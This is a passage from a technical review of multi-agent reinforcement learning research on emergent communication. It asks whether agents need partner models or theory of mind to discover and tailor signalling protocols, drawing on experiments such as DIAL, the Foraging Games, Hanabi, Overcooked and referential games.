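*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) applied deep neural networks to the problem and compared two ways of training them. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent uses reward to estimate the value of each action and message. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the training software temporarily connects the agents' networks, and the message enters the receiver's network as a continuous number. The software calculates how a small change in that number would have changed the receiver's error, then adjusts the sender to reduce that error. After training, the agents exchange binary symbols.

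A small game from the paper shows why this makes a difference. Sender and receiver each see a random bit, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The receiver takes one of two actions, *a*, and the reward is

$$r=(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a}$$

Until the agents have a code, rewards of +1 and −1 follow every message equally often. The sender estimates that each message is worth zero, which is correct on average, so RIAL gives it nothing to learn from. DIAL multiplies the receiver's error by the effect of the message on the receiver's estimate. That effect depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the products don't have to average to zero over many rounds.

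Foerster and colleagues also used a riddle in which a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner a day to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can use the switch to leave a one-bit message for the next visitor, or can announce that everyone has visited, which frees all the prisoners if true and gets them all executed if false. With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four prisoners, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a switch. In another task, where agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they had seen, one bit at a time, RIAL failed and DIAL learned a binary code.

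DIAL trains the sender with very precise information about how its partner responds. The software discards that information after using it, so the finished sender has no built-in partner model. Eccles and colleagues object that passing gradients between agents in effect treats them as a single entity. The comparison supports part of the discovery claim, because information about a partner's responses made a protocol easier to find. It also shows that the agent itself doesn't need to hold that information.

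Eccles and colleagues added training terms that keep the agents separate. At intervals during the digit task, they measured the joint discovery problem directly by calculating how much each agent could gain from using the channel as well as possible, given its partner's current behaviour. Without the added terms, both agents' potential gains stayed low throughout training. When the listener's term encouraged it to react to messages, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed. When the speaker's term encouraged varied messages, the listener's rose first.

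In their treasure game, pairs with both terms beat the best score achieved without a channel in 94% of 50 runs, compared with 28% for pairs with neither. So ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes finds a useful protocol without the extra terms, even in a task with movement and delayed reward. Many protocols were incomplete even with the terms. In a typical run with both, the finder reported on only one of the four tunnels, and its clearest symbol was right about 75% of the time.

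### Codes that work in one direction

In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave their agents almost no help. In their Foraging Games, two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid, and each sees only the 3 × 3 area around itself. One game has two items with different scores, and each agent sees the score of only one. Both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment, within ten steps. At every step, each sends one of four symbols. The agents can't see each other, and they share no parameters, gradients or training signals beyond the common reward. They succeeded more than 95% of the time.

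To find out what the messages carried, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from an agent's sequence of symbols. The probes recovered item scores and positions at rates above chance. In another game, agents had to collect items in the order they had appeared, and could exchange messages only when next to each other. Probes could recover when and where an item had appeared, so the messages carried information about past events.

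Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues then paired each agent with a copy of itself. Two agents that had trained together succeeded in 98.7% of episodes, but an agent and its own copy succeeded in only 6.5%. Each pair had developed two one-way codes, one for agent A's messages to B and one for B's messages to A. Only B received A's messages during training, so A never had to send messages that it could understand itself, and the same was true of B.

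Letting agents sometimes play with themselves during training raised their success with a copy of themselves to 96.8%. Adding a third agent raised it to 94.4% without any self-play. With three agents, A has to follow messages from both B and C without being told which one it is paired with, so training favours B and C sending similar messages. The same applies to every other pair. Once all three send similar messages, each can also follow a copy of itself. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues prove a version of this argument, assuming that an agent's success falls as a new partner's messages differ more from those it already follows.

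Much simpler agents run into the same problem. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents took turns as sender and receiver in a game with two states and two actions. Each agent kept separate tallies, for sending and for responding, of the reward that had followed each signal. The sender never saw the receiver's action, and neither knew which action suited which state. Over 1,000 repetitions, pairs reached essentially full reward. In about 40% of the runs they used the signals in the same way, and in another 40% they used them in opposite ways. For example, agent A might send signal X for red and agent B respond with the action that suits red, while B sends X for green and A responds with the action that suits green. Communication succeeds in both directions, so neither agent has a reason to change.

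The difference appeared when a third agent joined. Pairs that used signals in the same way returned to full reward, but the opposed pairs generally didn't, and the average over all runs settled at 80% of the maximum. By then the original agents had stopped exploring and their tallies never faded, so their failure to adapt may be partly due to the learning rule. When three agents had all played with one another from the start, the sender, in the receiver's place, would have acted as the receiver did in 98% of episodes. When two of the three never met, the figure was 50%. A larger group isn't enough to make agents use signals in the same way, because two agents that only talk to a third can learn to send the same signals while the third sends different ones.

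These pairs' messages are informative and useful, although the title calls their success a misunderstanding. A person reading the messages could misunderstand them by assuming that a symbol means the same thing whoever sends it. The opposite codes also rule out one simple kind of partner model, in which an agent chooses its messages by considering how it would respond to them itself. For that to work, the partner would have to respond as the agent would, and a copy of the agent would then understand the messages too.

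### Reading a partner's movements

Agents can also get information from what their partners do. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained further groups of agents without a channel, some of which could see each other. They tested the agents only when both items had high scores, because an agent that sees a very low score can guess that the other item is better. Agents that could neither talk nor see each other succeeded 40% of the time, those that could only see each other 60%, and those that could only talk 85%.

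A visible partner walking towards an item gives some evidence about its score. An agent could use that evidence by inferring what its partner had seen, or it could just learn that going where the partner goes tends to succeed. The success rates don't show which of these happened. Seeing a partner also makes it easier to arrive at an item together, so some of the 20-point gain may not come from information about scores.

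Physical contact can carry even more information. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) compared three simulated robot tasks in which only one of two agents sees which of four targets is correct. In the uncoupled task, an aerial observer directs a ground vehicle it cannot touch. In the partly coupled task, two robot arms move a bar that they hold only by friction. In the rigidly coupled task, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, so each can feel where the other is going.

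They compared a learned sender with an engineered one that names the target. Both could send one of four symbols (2 bits) per decision. In an earlier comparison, *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), an engineered sender also did better, but the learned messages had only one bit, while the engineered ones summarised a simulation of the sender's own future moves. Hill and colleagues' learned messages influenced behaviour but had little effect on success. One agent moved up in 13.5% of cases after one symbol and 4.5% after the other, yet replacing every message with the same symbol lowered success only from 89.4% to 88.6%.

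Chauhan and Bera ran each condition with 25 random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the course of training. The average success rates are below, where "full information" means a channel without the 2-bit limit.

| Task | Full information | Engineered sender | Learned sender | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Partly coupled | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
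| Rigidly coupled | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

With rigid coupling, messages add nothing because the handles already carry the information. In the uncoupled task, the success rate without messages is zero, but this exaggerates the value of a channel because the silent vehicle had learned to stand still. A scripted vehicle that drives to one of the four sectors at random succeeds 24.2% of the time, and the learned messages are clearly useful even against that baseline.

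In the partly coupled task, the learned sender's advantage over silence could easily be chance. The engineered sender succeeded far more often with the same number of symbols, so 2 bits were enough. It has no partner model either, but it is consistent from the first round, so the joint discovery problem never arises.

The learned channel in these runs used a form of DIAL. Chauhan and Bera also tried RIAL, the older method that had struggled with four prisoners, and it reached 0.691, which was reliably better than silence. Passing gradients between agents therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage, though the two averages are too uncertain to rank the methods with confidence. The engineered sender still beat RIAL by 0.245. Chauhan and Bera tested the training terms from Eccles and colleagues on the uncoupled task, where nearly everything works. Testing them on the partly coupled task would be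 more informative.

### Was discovery the obstacle?

To find out why the learned sender failed, Chauhan and Bera started new runs from the parameters of agents that had trained with the engineered sender. The receiver already responded to messages, but the sender had yet to learn what to send. Success rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 seeds, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 did not change. Because the learned channel could support a good protocol and keep it during further training, they conclude that the original runs had failed to discover one.

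That is probably right, but the size of the improvement exaggerates the evidence for it. The new runs inherited the arms' movement skills as well as the habit of listening, and they trained for 15 million steps on top of the earlier agents' 15 million. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge both problems. The inherited skills are a serious concern because, in the results for individual seeds, silent pairs fell into the same two clusters of high and low success as pairs with a learned channel. Some pairs evidently learned to do the task well without messages, so inherited skill at handling the bar might have helped the new runs regardless of the channel. Starting other runs from a silent pair's parameters, with the same extra training, would show how much that skill helped.

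The claim that coupling determines the value of a channel also needs more evidence, because the three tasks differ in their bodies and goals as well as in physical contact. In the two-arm task, Chauhan and Bera made messages necessary by hiding the bar and the partner's hand from one arm's sensors, but they didn't test the agents without hiding them. The learned sender may have failed because silent pairs already succeed about half the time, so a weak signal has less to add than it does for the ground vehicle. The lopsided two-door game had a similar difficulty.

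The most striking cross-play result came from the uncoupled task, where learned codes worked well. When Chauhan and Bera paired senders and receivers from different runs, in all 600 possible combinations, success fell from 0.980 to 0.144. The scripted vehicle that guesses did better than this, so following messages from another run's sender was worse than having no messages.

The best relabelling of the symbols recovered about 17% of the lost success, and a deliberately scrambled one recovered about 9%. Relabelling would have repaired the loss if the runs had only assigned the same four meanings to different symbols, so the codes apparently divide up the situations differently. On average, a symbol carried some information about the target's sector and a similar amount about the direction the vehicle needed to steer. A sender that has only had one receiver can settle on whatever mixture of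 the two that receiver happens to use.

### What follows for the necessity claim

The evolved robots are strong evidence against the necessity claim, for much the same reason as the urn learners. Thirty direct connections were enough to produce an informative and useful protocol, and no part of the controller predicts how another robot will respond to its light. The robots also had to steer and find food, so the result isn't limited to abstract games where agents choose only a signal or an act. The codes evolved over hundreds of generations, so it's unclear how easily a single pair of learners would find one.

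The Foraging Games agents are weaker evidence, although they were trained with fewer aids than most. Each has a recurrent memory and a part that estimates future reward. That reward depends on whether the partner will reach the right item at the right moment, so training favours learning anything that helps predict this. The network may represent where its partner is heading, or even which item its partner has seen. An agent's failure with copies of itself shows that it wasn't using itself as a stand-in for its partner, but it may still have had a detailed model of the one partner it trained with.

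These agents may therefore have had a partner model even without a module built for one. The experiments do show that agents can discover a protocol without a purpose-built partner model, and that discovery can be much easier when the receiver has some early reason to listen. None of them tested whether a sender would tell an ignorant partner more than an informed one, so they provide no evidence for or against the tailoring claim.

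## Experiments that add a partner model

Researchers have also given agents a partner model and checked whether communication improves. It usually does, but the partner model is rarely the only difference between the agents being compared. The agent that has one often also earns an extra reward, gets information about its partner during training that the comparison agent doesn't, or has a larger network. Any of these could produce the improvement.

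### Treating the partner as a copy of oneself

The simplest partner model needs no data about the partner. In the obverter strategy, the sender considers how it would interpret each signal itself and sends one it would interpret correctly. This predicts the receiver's behaviour only as far as the two agents resemble each other. It would have failed for pairs in the Foraging Games, whose members could not understand messages from copies of themselves.

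In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025) studied agents that are similar because they have learned to see the same things. Ten agents practised recognising greyscale photographs from ten classes, including palm trees, spiders and rockets. They then had to communicate a class to each other by drawing three curves on a canvas. Each agent interpreted the drawings with the network it used for photographs. Three curves cannot closely resemble a photograph of a palm tree, so a sender that only tries to imitate the photograph fails to communicate the class.

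Some agents learned to draw from reward alone. Others made several drawings and scored each drawing *d* for the intended class *c* by

$$\text{score}(d,c)=\frac{R_c(d)}{\sum_{k\neq c}R_k(d)}$$

where *R*<sub>c</sub>(*d*) is how strongly the agent's own network responds to the drawing as an example of class *c*, and the sum covers all the other classes. Suppose one scribble gets a response of 0.10 for "palm tree" and 0.02 for all other classes together, while another gets 0.30 and 0.20. The first scores 5 and the second 1.5. The first is a worse palm tree, but it looks even less like anything else. Receivers ran the same reasoning in reverse, with a correction in favour of classes that are hard to draw.

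Agents that reasoned this way could communicate about half of the classes almost at once, while the other agents struggled for hundreds of epochs (units of training). This supports the discovery claim but not the necessity claim, because agents learned to communicate from reward alone in an easier version with handwritten digits. The comparison is also uneven, because the reasoning agents made ten drawings at the start of training and sent the best one. A fairer comparison would use an agent that also made ten drawings but chose among them by what had earned reward before.

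### Asking why the partner chose that signal

A receiver can also consider what its partner could have sent instead. *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a blue sphere, a red sphere and a blue cone. A teacher wants a student to pick the blue sphere but may name only one colour or one shape, and no single word identifies it. But a teacher who meant the cone would probably have said "cone", so "blue" suggests the sphere.

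The rational speech act model, which Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, describe, turns this into a calculation. If all objects and words are equally likely beforehand, a speaker *S* chooses word *m* for object *o* in proportion to how well a simpler listener *L* would understand it, and a more sophisticated listener works backwards from that speaker:

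$$S_n(m\mid o)=\frac{L_{n-1}(o\mid m)}{\sum_{m'}L_{n-1}(o\mid m')},\qquad L_n(o\mid m)=\frac{S_{n-1}(m\mid o)}{\sum_{o'}S_{n-1}(m\mid o')}$$

For the word "blue", the steps come out as follows.

| Step | Blue sphere | Blue cone | Red sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability for each object after "blue" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chance that a speaker with this listener in mind says "blue" for the object | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
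| Probability for a listener who expects that speaker | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Chance that a speaker with that listener in mind says "blue" | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Probability for a listener who expects that speaker | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |

Further rounds bring the sphere's probability closer to two-thirds but never past it, because this speaker sometimes uses the vaguer word. If the speaker always used the clearest word, it would never say "blue" for the cone, and a listener who knew that would be certain after one round that it meant the sphere.

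In this example the words already have meanings. Recursion helps much less when agents have only a faint regularity to work with. Suppose that in the two-door game with equal odds, a receiver thinks that symbol 1 means "left" with probability 0.55, and that symbol 2 means "right" with the same probability. A speaker who chooses in proportion sends symbol 1 for "left" 55% of the time, and the next listener again believes it with probability 0.55, so further rounds change nothing. A speaker who acts on the small difference every time, always sending the better symbol, makes the code perfect in one step, as the 1-step modellers of Lőrincz and colleagues did. Deeper recursion can even hurt, since two 2-step modellers in those simulations agreed only about half the time. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij studied such deeper reasoning in *Higher-order theory of mind in the tacit communication game*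 (2015), where agents have to communicate through their actions.

Yuan and colleagues' agents learned the recursion through training instead of having it programmed in. The teacher modelled the student's beliefs by learning to predict how each possible message would change the probabilities that the student gave to the candidates, and it used these predictions to choose what to send. The two agents trained in turns, with one held fixed while the other adapted. In one task, the candidates were sets of digits and the teacher could send one symbol. After the first phase of training, the teacher reliably used a symbol that fitted only the target whenever one existed. In the next phase, the student learned to rule out any candidate that the teacher could have identified with such a symbol, the same reasoning as in the cone example.

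Yuan and colleagues compared this pair with their own reconstructions of two earlier methods. One comparison teacher saw all the candidates but did not predict the student's beliefs, and the other saw only the target.

| Candidates | Predicts the student's beliefs | Sees all candidates | Sees only the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 98.9% | 96.8% | 79.1% |
| Seven | 93.2% | 80.8% | 64.2% |

The last column mostly shows how hard it is to describe something without knowing the alternatives. The middle column is the relevant comparison, and it shows a gain of 12.4 percentage points with seven candidates. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the comparison agents trained for more iterations. But during training the student passed its actual beliefs to the teacher after every message, and the comparison teachers never received comparable information.

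In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues taught agents in advance which symbol stood for which attribute, then tested them on images of objects they had not trained on. With four candidates, the teacher that predicted beliefs was now only slightly ahead of the one that just saw the candidates (98.6% against 97.0%), and with seven it was slightly behind (87.9% against 88.8%). The belief-predicting teacher kept to the meanings it had learned far more often, however. Modelling the student's beliefs added little accuracy once both pairs began with a sensible code, which suggests that much of the original gain came from finding a better code.

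### Rewarding a sender for its effect on the partner

In several experiments the partner model's job is to calculate a reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid agents for changing what others do. When agent *k* sends a message *m*, its extra reward for influencing agent *j* is

$$c=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j\mid m,s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j\mid s_j)\,\big]$$

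The first term gives the probabilities of *j*'s actions after this message. The second averages them over the messages *k* might have sent, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart the two distributions are. If a receiver goes left 90% of the time after one symbol and 10% after another, and the sender uses both equally often, the reward is about 0.53 bits per message. If the receiver ignores the symbols, the reward is zero.

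The agents collected apples in two games in which each agent has an incentive to take more than its share. Of the three experiments, only the third used a learned partner model. In the first two, the training software calculated influence from the other agents' actual policies. In the third, each agent trained a model of the others' behaviour, a network that predicted their actions, and calculated its own influence reward from those predictions.

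The second experiment tested an explicit communication channel. The comparison agents had the same network but learned what messages to send only from the reward for collecting apples. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples for most of training. In one of the games, the best setting gave the message-sending part of the network no reward from apples. The improvement therefore came from the influence reward, and the agents had no learned partner model. Jaques and colleagues report that agents also needed the influence reward to coordinate in the third experiment, so a model of behaviour can replace the software's privileged access.

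Agents trained to influence others sometimes developed a code without a communication channel. In one run of the first experiment, an agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movements signalled to another agent that there were apples outside that agent's field of view.

Eccles and colleagues also rewarded speakers for influence, in their digit task, but the method failed completely. Jaques and colleagues argue that messages that influence the receiver must be useful to it, because the receiver earns reward only from the environment and can ignore messages that don't help. This is reasonable once the receiver has finished learning, but early in training its responses to symbols are partly accidental, and a sender can earn influence rewards for provoking them.

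Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, rewarded agents for something closer to informing. Their agents have no communication channel, so they must reveal what they know through their actions. A belief network estimates an agent's hidden information from its past actions, and the agent earns a bonus when its latest action makes that estimate more accurate than ever before. If an action raises the estimated probability of the truth from one-third to two-thirds, the bonus is 1 bit. Repeating the action earns nothing more if the estimate stays the same.

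One test was bidding in bridge, where partners use their bids to describe their hands to each other. The opposing pair always passed. Tian and colleagues trained a comparison pair with the same architecture and schedule, including the belief network, but without the bonus. It learned faster than the full method at first and more slowly later. This comparison is cleaner than most, but it tests only the bonus, since both pairs could model their partner's cards. A pair that ignored partners also started faster, but the full method overtook it after about 400 iterations.

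Their second test is more informative about partner models. A guide knew which of three landmarks a listener should go to, but could communicate only by moving. The guide had no access to the listener's belief network, so it used its own to judge how informative its movements were. With the bonus, the guide learned to approach the right landmark and the listener followed. Without the bonus, the listener ignored the guide and went to a point between the three landmarks, a sensible place to wait if it had no information.

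The guide's belief network was used only to set the bonus during training. When the trained guide acts, its policy takes in only its own velocity, the positions of the landmarks and the listener's goal. A trained guide could also lead a listener that had no belief network. As with DIAL, a prediction about the partner helped the agents find a protocol that they could then use without the prediction.

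### Exploration makes actions harder to read

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They may give only limited hints, so much of the information has to come from asking why a partner made a particular move. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show why this is hard to learn. A common way to explore is to take a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. If there are |*U*| possible actions, the probability of action *u* when the hidden situation is τ is

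$$\pi(u\mid\tau)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[u=u^*(\tau)]+\frac{\varepsilon}{|U|}$$

where *u*\*(τ) is the action the partner would choose without exploring. The last term is the same in every situation, so it tells the observer nothing and dilutes what the action would otherwise reveal.

Suppose a partner would give a certain hint only if you hold a rare card, which you do 5% of the time, and there are ten possible actions. If the partner never explores, the hint makes you certain that you have the card. If it picks a random action with probability ε = 0.2, the hint makes you only 68% sure, and at ε = 0.5, 37%. Exploration most weakens the signals that would be most informative, because they indicate rare events, so accidental hints make up a larger share of the hints you see.

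Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by exploring with whole rules, each of which assigns an action to every hand a player might hold. Because everyone knows which rule is in use, an action still reveals something about the hand even when the players are only trying the rule out. The method also keeps a running estimate of the hidden cards, using only what all players know. It set a record at Hanabi for learning agents, but Hu and Foerster point out that it needs expert knowledge of the game and a lot of computation.

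Hu and Foerster's solution is much simpler. During training, each agent still explores, but its teammates also see the action it would have taken without exploring. After training, agents stop exploring, so the two actions are the same and teammates no longer need the extra information. The method set a new record among learning methods for groups of two to five players who had trained together.

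Hu and Foerster describe Hanabi as a test of theory of mind and explain the problem as one of inferring why a partner acted. But their agents don't explicitly calculate anyone's beliefs. A recurrent network learns whatever summary of past moves helps it play, and is sometimes also trained to predict hidden features of the game. Hu and Foerster's new method adds clearer information about the partner's intended action. For the discovery claim, this shows that having such information during training helps, which is weaker than showing that a model of the partner helps.

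### Meeting a partner for the first time

An agent that models its partner should have an advantage when the partner changes. Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* with agents that estimate both what the partner privately knows and what the partner believes about the agent's own private information. In a kitchen game, a chef knows which of four dishes to make, and the chef and an assistant take turns adding ingredients. The game ends if either adds a wrong one. In a scheduling game, two agents with private calendars look for a free slot while revealing as little as they can.

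After training, Yuan and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs. They also tested a version of the agent with an ordinary memory variable in place of the estimate of the partner's beliefs.

| Agents | Kitchen, own partner | Kitchen, new partner | Scheduling, own partner | Scheduling, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates | 95.2% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 70.3% |
| No estimate of the partner's beliefs | – | 88.0% | – | 61.2% |
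| Bayesian Action Decoder | 95.5% | 38.0% | 78.3% | 46.9% |
| COMA, which trains agents with a shared critic | 90.0% | 43.9% | 94.9% | 52.3% |

Modelling the partner's beliefs adds 4.5 points in the kitchen task and 9.1 in the scheduling task. Of these experiments, this comes closest to a matched comparison, because the agent without the belief model keeps most of the design. The match is inexact because the belief estimate was trained on the partner's reported beliefs, and a plain memory variable has no such training target.

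In the kitchen, the much larger difference is between the reduced agent, at 88%, and the other methods, at less than 50%. Something the reduced agent kept must explain this, such as its estimate of what the partner knows or its training in turns. The chef's typical opening move suggests why these agents coped with strangers. If only one dish contains ingredient 3 and that dish is the target, the chef starts with ingredient 3. Any assistant that considers which dishes fit can understand this move without learning a private code. But because the move would suit any partner, it is not evidence for the tailoring claim, which is about fitting messages to a particular one.

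Zhu and colleagues tested whether a speaker could learn to adapt its captions to a particular listener. The speaker had to describe an image so that the listener could pick it out of ten. Each listener had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, divided unevenly among ten human languages, so a good caption for one listener could be useless to another. For every image, the speaker produced 50 candidate captions, five in each language. Over 20 games with the same listener, it used that listener's earlier choices to update a network that predicted how the listener would respond to each caption.

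With listeners it had not met in training, this speaker succeeded in 58.2% of games. A speaker that chose the caption it rated highest itself succeeded in 37.4%, and one with a fixed model of a single listener succeeded in 42.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from adapting to the individual listener. When the adapting speaker could consult the actual listener instead of its model, success rose to 91.2%, so a good caption was usually available. Zhu and colleagues call the model's parameters the listener's "mental state", but the model predicts the listener's choices.

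The experiment supports a modest form of the tailoring claim, in which the speaker adjusts to what a listener can understand. However, neither comparison speaker learned during the session. A speaker with no model of how the listener responds to particular captions could still use the twenty games to try ten languages and stay with one that works. Without such a speaker as a control, it's hard to tell how much of the gain requires a partner model and how much comes from simply using feedback.

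*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) adds a better control. The agents were trained for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The usual approach is to train one agent with many different partners. Ni and colleagues instead sorted the partners into groups with compatible styles and trained a specialist agent for each group. When the system is paired with an unfamiliar partner, prediction networks use the partner's behaviour to estimate what it will do next, and from that, which group it belongs to. The specialist for that group then takes over.

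This agent equalled or beat the single all-purpose agent in six of seven kitchen layouts when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. Performance dropped when Ni and colleagues removed the part that chooses among specialists, so the extra capacity of several specialists over one generalist can't be the whole explanation. Predicting just the partner's next basic action, such as a step to the left, worked nearly as well as predicting goals such as fetching an onion.

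Ni and colleagues also used a small signalling game with 16 rounds. The sender sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. The receiver then guesses the number or declines to guess, gaining a point for a right guess and losing one for a wrong guess. Senders use different codes, so the receiver can't interpret a new sender's actions at first, and guessing at random would lose half a point per round on average. The true number appears after each round, so the receiver can try to work out the code. As the number of training partners grew, the single all-purpose receiver had increasing trouble adapting, while the one that tried to recognise the sender's type could still adapt. The partner model in this game helps a receiver identify an existing code, which is a different task from creating one.

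### Keeping track of who knows what

The tailoring claim is mainly about partners who lack particular knowledge. Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) built a game around such partners in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*. Three or four agents move around a grid, and each begins with some of the available facts. An agent can see everyone but hears only those next to it. It earns reward by hearing facts new to it and by telling others facts new to them. An agent that has collected every fact can go to its own base for a large reward, but it then forgets the facts it learned from others. To do well, an agent must therefore remember who has heard what and notice when someone has forgotten it.

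The agents with a partner model keep a table of which agent knows which fact, and a rule updates it at every step. If A says something while B and C are within earshot, the rule records that B and C know it. If B then visits its base with a full collection, the rule clears what B had learned. The agents have to guess what was said in conversations they cannot hear. One version assumes that the speakers shared nothing, another assumes that the speaker chose the fact that the fewest listeners knew, and a third learns to estimate the probabilities.

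Sclar and colleagues compared these agents with one that had only a general-purpose memory. Across 12 settings, the best version with a table earned 42% more on average. With three agents and nine facts on a small grid, the first two versions earned 33 and 34 points per agent. Memory alone earned 18, and an agent that could see what everyone knew earned 41. A simple scripted strategy earned 58, so even the informed agent had not learned to play well. With only three facts, the table gave no clear advantage, and an agent with no memory did about as well as the rest.

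The table represents knowledge and ignorance, so this is the most direct evidence here for tailoring. But the designers wrote the rules that update it, and those rules contain a lot of information about how the game works, which the agent with ordinary memory had to discover for itself. The published averages suggest that this information matters. The version that assumes sensible conversations beat memory alone by about 39%, while the one that had to learn its estimates did about 6% worse than memory. The experiment shows that an accurate record of who knows what is useful, but it gives much less reason to think that adding a trainable partner model will produce one.

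Sclar and colleagues also gave their agents specific tests of theory of mind, which the agents mostly failed. The exception was a test that should require predicting what one agent thinks about another. Agents with a table passed it between 69% and 75% of the time, but the agent with no memory passed it 74% of the time. Agents could therefore pass this test without a record of what others know.

The facts in this game have fixed meanings, and Zhu and colleagues' captions are in human languages, so neither experiment could have shown that partner models help agents discover a code.

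### What the gains support

| Experiment | What the agent predicts | What else the comparison agent lacked | Claim that the gain supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiegel and colleagues | How it would read its own drawing | A choice among several drawings | Discovery |
| Yuan and colleagues, teacher and student | The student's beliefs | The student's true beliefs during training | Mostly discovery |
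| Jaques and colleagues | Others' actions, in one experiment of three | A reward for influence | Discovery, through the reward |
| Tian and colleagues | Hidden information that actions reveal | A reward for informing | Discovery, through the reward |
| Hu and Foerster | Nothing explicit about the partner's beliefs | Sight of the partner's intended action | Discovery, through better information |
| Yuan and colleagues, kitchen and scheduling | The partner's knowledge and beliefs | The partner's reported beliefs during training | Codes that strangers can read |
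| Zhu and colleagues | The listener's choices | Any learning from feedback in the session | Tailoring to ability |
| Ni and colleagues | The partner's next actions or goals | Specialist policies | Adapting to a partner's habits |
| Sclar and colleagues | Who knows which fact | Hand-written rules of the game | Tailoring to knowledge |

The discovery claim has some support, since agents often find better codes when their training includes something about the partner. It is much less clear that the agent has to represent the partner, because none of these experiments compares its partner model with the training terms from Eccles and colleagues, which don't involve predicting anything about a partner.

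A matched comparison could use the two-door game. All agents would have the same network size, rewards and information during training, and each would also learn to predict something. One group would predict what the partner has seen, and another would predict the partner's next action. A control group would predict something equally difficult but unrelated to the partner, such as the path of an object in the background. A fourth group would make the same unrelated prediction and also train with the terms from Eccles and colleagues.

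A test of discovery would start the agents without a signalling code, impose no penalty for sending signals, and measure how many runs reach a useful protocol and how soon. If agents that predict their partner do no better than those with the extra training terms, then a partner model helps by getting agents to use the channel early, which simpler methods can also do.

To test tailoring, all groups would have to start from the same working code, much as Chauhan and Bera started new runs from agents trained with an engineered sender. Each message would now carry a small penalty, so a sender should stay silent when its partner already knows where the prize is. During training, all partners facing the prize, and no others, would have seen it. The test would then break that link by including partners that saw the prize earlier but now face away, and partners that face it but have their view blocked.

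If the control group also passed, then either tailoring doesn't require a partner model, or these agents developed one without training to predict their partner. Researchers could tell which only by examining the agents' networks.

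## Whether partner models form inside networks on their own

Defenders of the necessity claim can argue that agents like those in the Foraging Games learned a hidden partner model during training. Urn learners and robots with thirty connections are too simple for this argument to work. It is more plausible for recurrent networks with a hundred or more units, and researchers have found information about partners in networks that nobody designed to hold it. So far, this has mostly been about where a partner is or how fast it works.

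### What a probe can detect

Probes, the simple classifiers used to extract facts from messages in the Foraging Games, can also be applied to a network's internal activity. Researchers run an agent many times, record its units' activity, and label each recording with the fact they want to detect, such as which door the partner will open. They train the classifier on some recordings and test it on the rest. The classifier usually just takes a weighted sum of the units' activity, so it can do little computation of its own. If it predicts the fact accurately in the test recordings, the network already holds that fact in an accessible form.

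A probe's accuracy has to be judged against a suitable baseline. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks, then used a probe to predict from one agent's activity where another would end up. A random guess is right a third of the time. But in a typical run, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could score almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. They removed this shortcut by shuffling the order of the agents in each training episode. The probe then scored 50–70% on the first internal layer and did worse on the raw inputs. These agents have no memory, so all the information must have been in the inputs, and the network had made it easier to read.

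Matiisen and colleagues describe this as modelling intentions. However, the inputs gave the other agents' positions but not their velocities, so the network was predicting behaviour from a snapshot, perhaps largely from which landmark each agent was nearest. The agents trained without shuffling had coordinated mainly through fixed habits, with each favouring a particular landmark, rather than by modelling their partners. When two scripted partners left only an agent's least favourite landmark free, the group covered all three landmarks in 2–3% of episodes, compared with 48% for agents that had trained together.

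### Cooks that learn how fast their partner works

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) looks for partner models inside agents that play the cooking game Overcooked. The two tasks are putting ingredients in a pot and serving the soup. The partner follows a fixed policy but has to wait a certain number of steps between actions, and this wait can differ between the tasks. The learning agent has a recurrent network with 128 units. It earns reward for delivering soup, with some extra reward for intermediate steps early in training, and nothing for predicting its partner. It can choose which task the partner works on, so it benefits from finding out which one the partner does faster.

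Mon-Williams and colleagues fixed the agent's own waiting time at two steps, because faster agents settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities and slower ones struggled to learn at all.

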